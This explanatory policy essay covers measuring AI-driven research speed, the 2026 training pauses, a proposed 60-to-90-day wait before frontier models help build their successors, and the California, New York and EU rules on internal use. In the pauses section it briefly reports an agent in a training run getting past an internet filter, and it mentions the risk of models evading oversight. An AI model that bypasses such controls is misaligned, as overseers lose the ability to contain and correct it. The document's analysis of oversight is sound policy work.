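perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ))

Here n is the number of text fragments, and each p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. If that probability is always one in six, the perplexity is 6, which is better because lower perplexity means better prediction.

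A company can calculate perplexity as soon as pretraining ends, without graders or a harness, and the model can't improve it by finding a flaw in a scoring program. But the figures are comparable only if every company uses the same text, splits it into tokens in a comparable way and keeps it out of the training data. Perplexity measured then also doesn't reflect what a model later learns through reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within a limit on perplexity and still make much better research agents.

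### Pauses and a proposed speed limit

Most of the pauses of 2026 followed accidents. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it described in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 20 September an agent in a training run got past an internet filter. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

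A capability threshold did play a part in one case. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026) that OpenAI could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. It acted before it was certain, as a company should when it gets an early warning. But hacking ability is easier to test than the pace of research, because a test can show directly whether a model breaks into a system.

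Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which exempts safety work. Amodei compares the rule to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

The effect of such a rule depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose the next model would take 180 days to build with the help of the current one. The company can keep working with the current model during the waiting period, then work faster with the new one.

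| Speed with the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as fast | 120 days | 125 days | 150 days |
| 10 times as fast | 18 days | 31 days | 99 days |

At today's modest speeds, the 14-day rule adds almost no delay, and a 90-day wait adds only a quarter to the schedule. If AI made research ten times as fast, the next model would take more than five times as long with a 90-day wait as without one. The comparison with a control rod is apt because the limit matters most when the process is about to run away. The wait also gives people time to study each model before it influences its successor.

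The rule would be hard to enforce. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research, and so which work is exempt from the 14-day wait. A new method for finding mistakes in a model's reasoning, for example, could make the model both safer and more capable. An inspector would need access to the company's records to see which model the researchers used, and enough understanding of the project to judge its purpose.

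Support for slowing down was wide but not universal. SiliconANGLE reports that prominent AI researchers signed an open letter in 2026 warning about recursive self-improvement. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Amodei's September call for a slower pace, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it.

The most common objection to such rules is competition. Amodei himself calls a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A rule that bound every American laboratory would keep them from losing ground to each other by waiting, but they could still lose ground to Chinese laboratories. By Amodei's figures, a single 90-day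 wait would use up between a quarter and half of the lead over China if Chinese developers did not slow down too.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that the plan makes the regulator a single point of failure. He says Amodei explains at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also expects complicated rules to favour established companies that can afford many lawyers. This worry is weaker for a waiting period that applies only to frontier models, since few newcomers can afford to train one. His objection about the regulator is more serious, because an agency that can extend a delay without limit could use that power to favour one company. A fixed maximum delay and a right of appeal would reduce this danger.

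### What the law and the White House accord require

In September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, external auditors and board committees (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). An auditor under the accord could examine how a company uses AI in its own research, but the accord gives nobody the power to make the company stop.

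California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that develop the largest AI models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. The law also covers models that developers use internally before release. Developers must explain how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks.

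But California lets each company choose its thresholds. If Anthropic had set its threshold at a threefold acceleration, the law would have required it to publish and follow that one instead. The state can act against a company that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. It would have a harder case against an accurate statement that left out how uncertain the company was, like the one in the August report.

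New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach closely, including the duty to manage risks from internal use. It also requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Officials would learn early of an event like the July break-in, but not of a gradual rise in the pace of research, which involves no single incident to report.

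The European Union's AI Act covers less of what happens inside a laboratory. Its duties for general-purpose models apply mainly to those that companies place on the European market, and it exempts models developed solely for scientific research. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, so the code covers some work before release.

The difference matters for models that companies never release. In August, Anthropic had no plan to release its internal Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than its best public model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). California's duties on internal use apply to such a model if it is large enough. Under the European law, a company could argue that a model it uses only to develop other models is not on the market.
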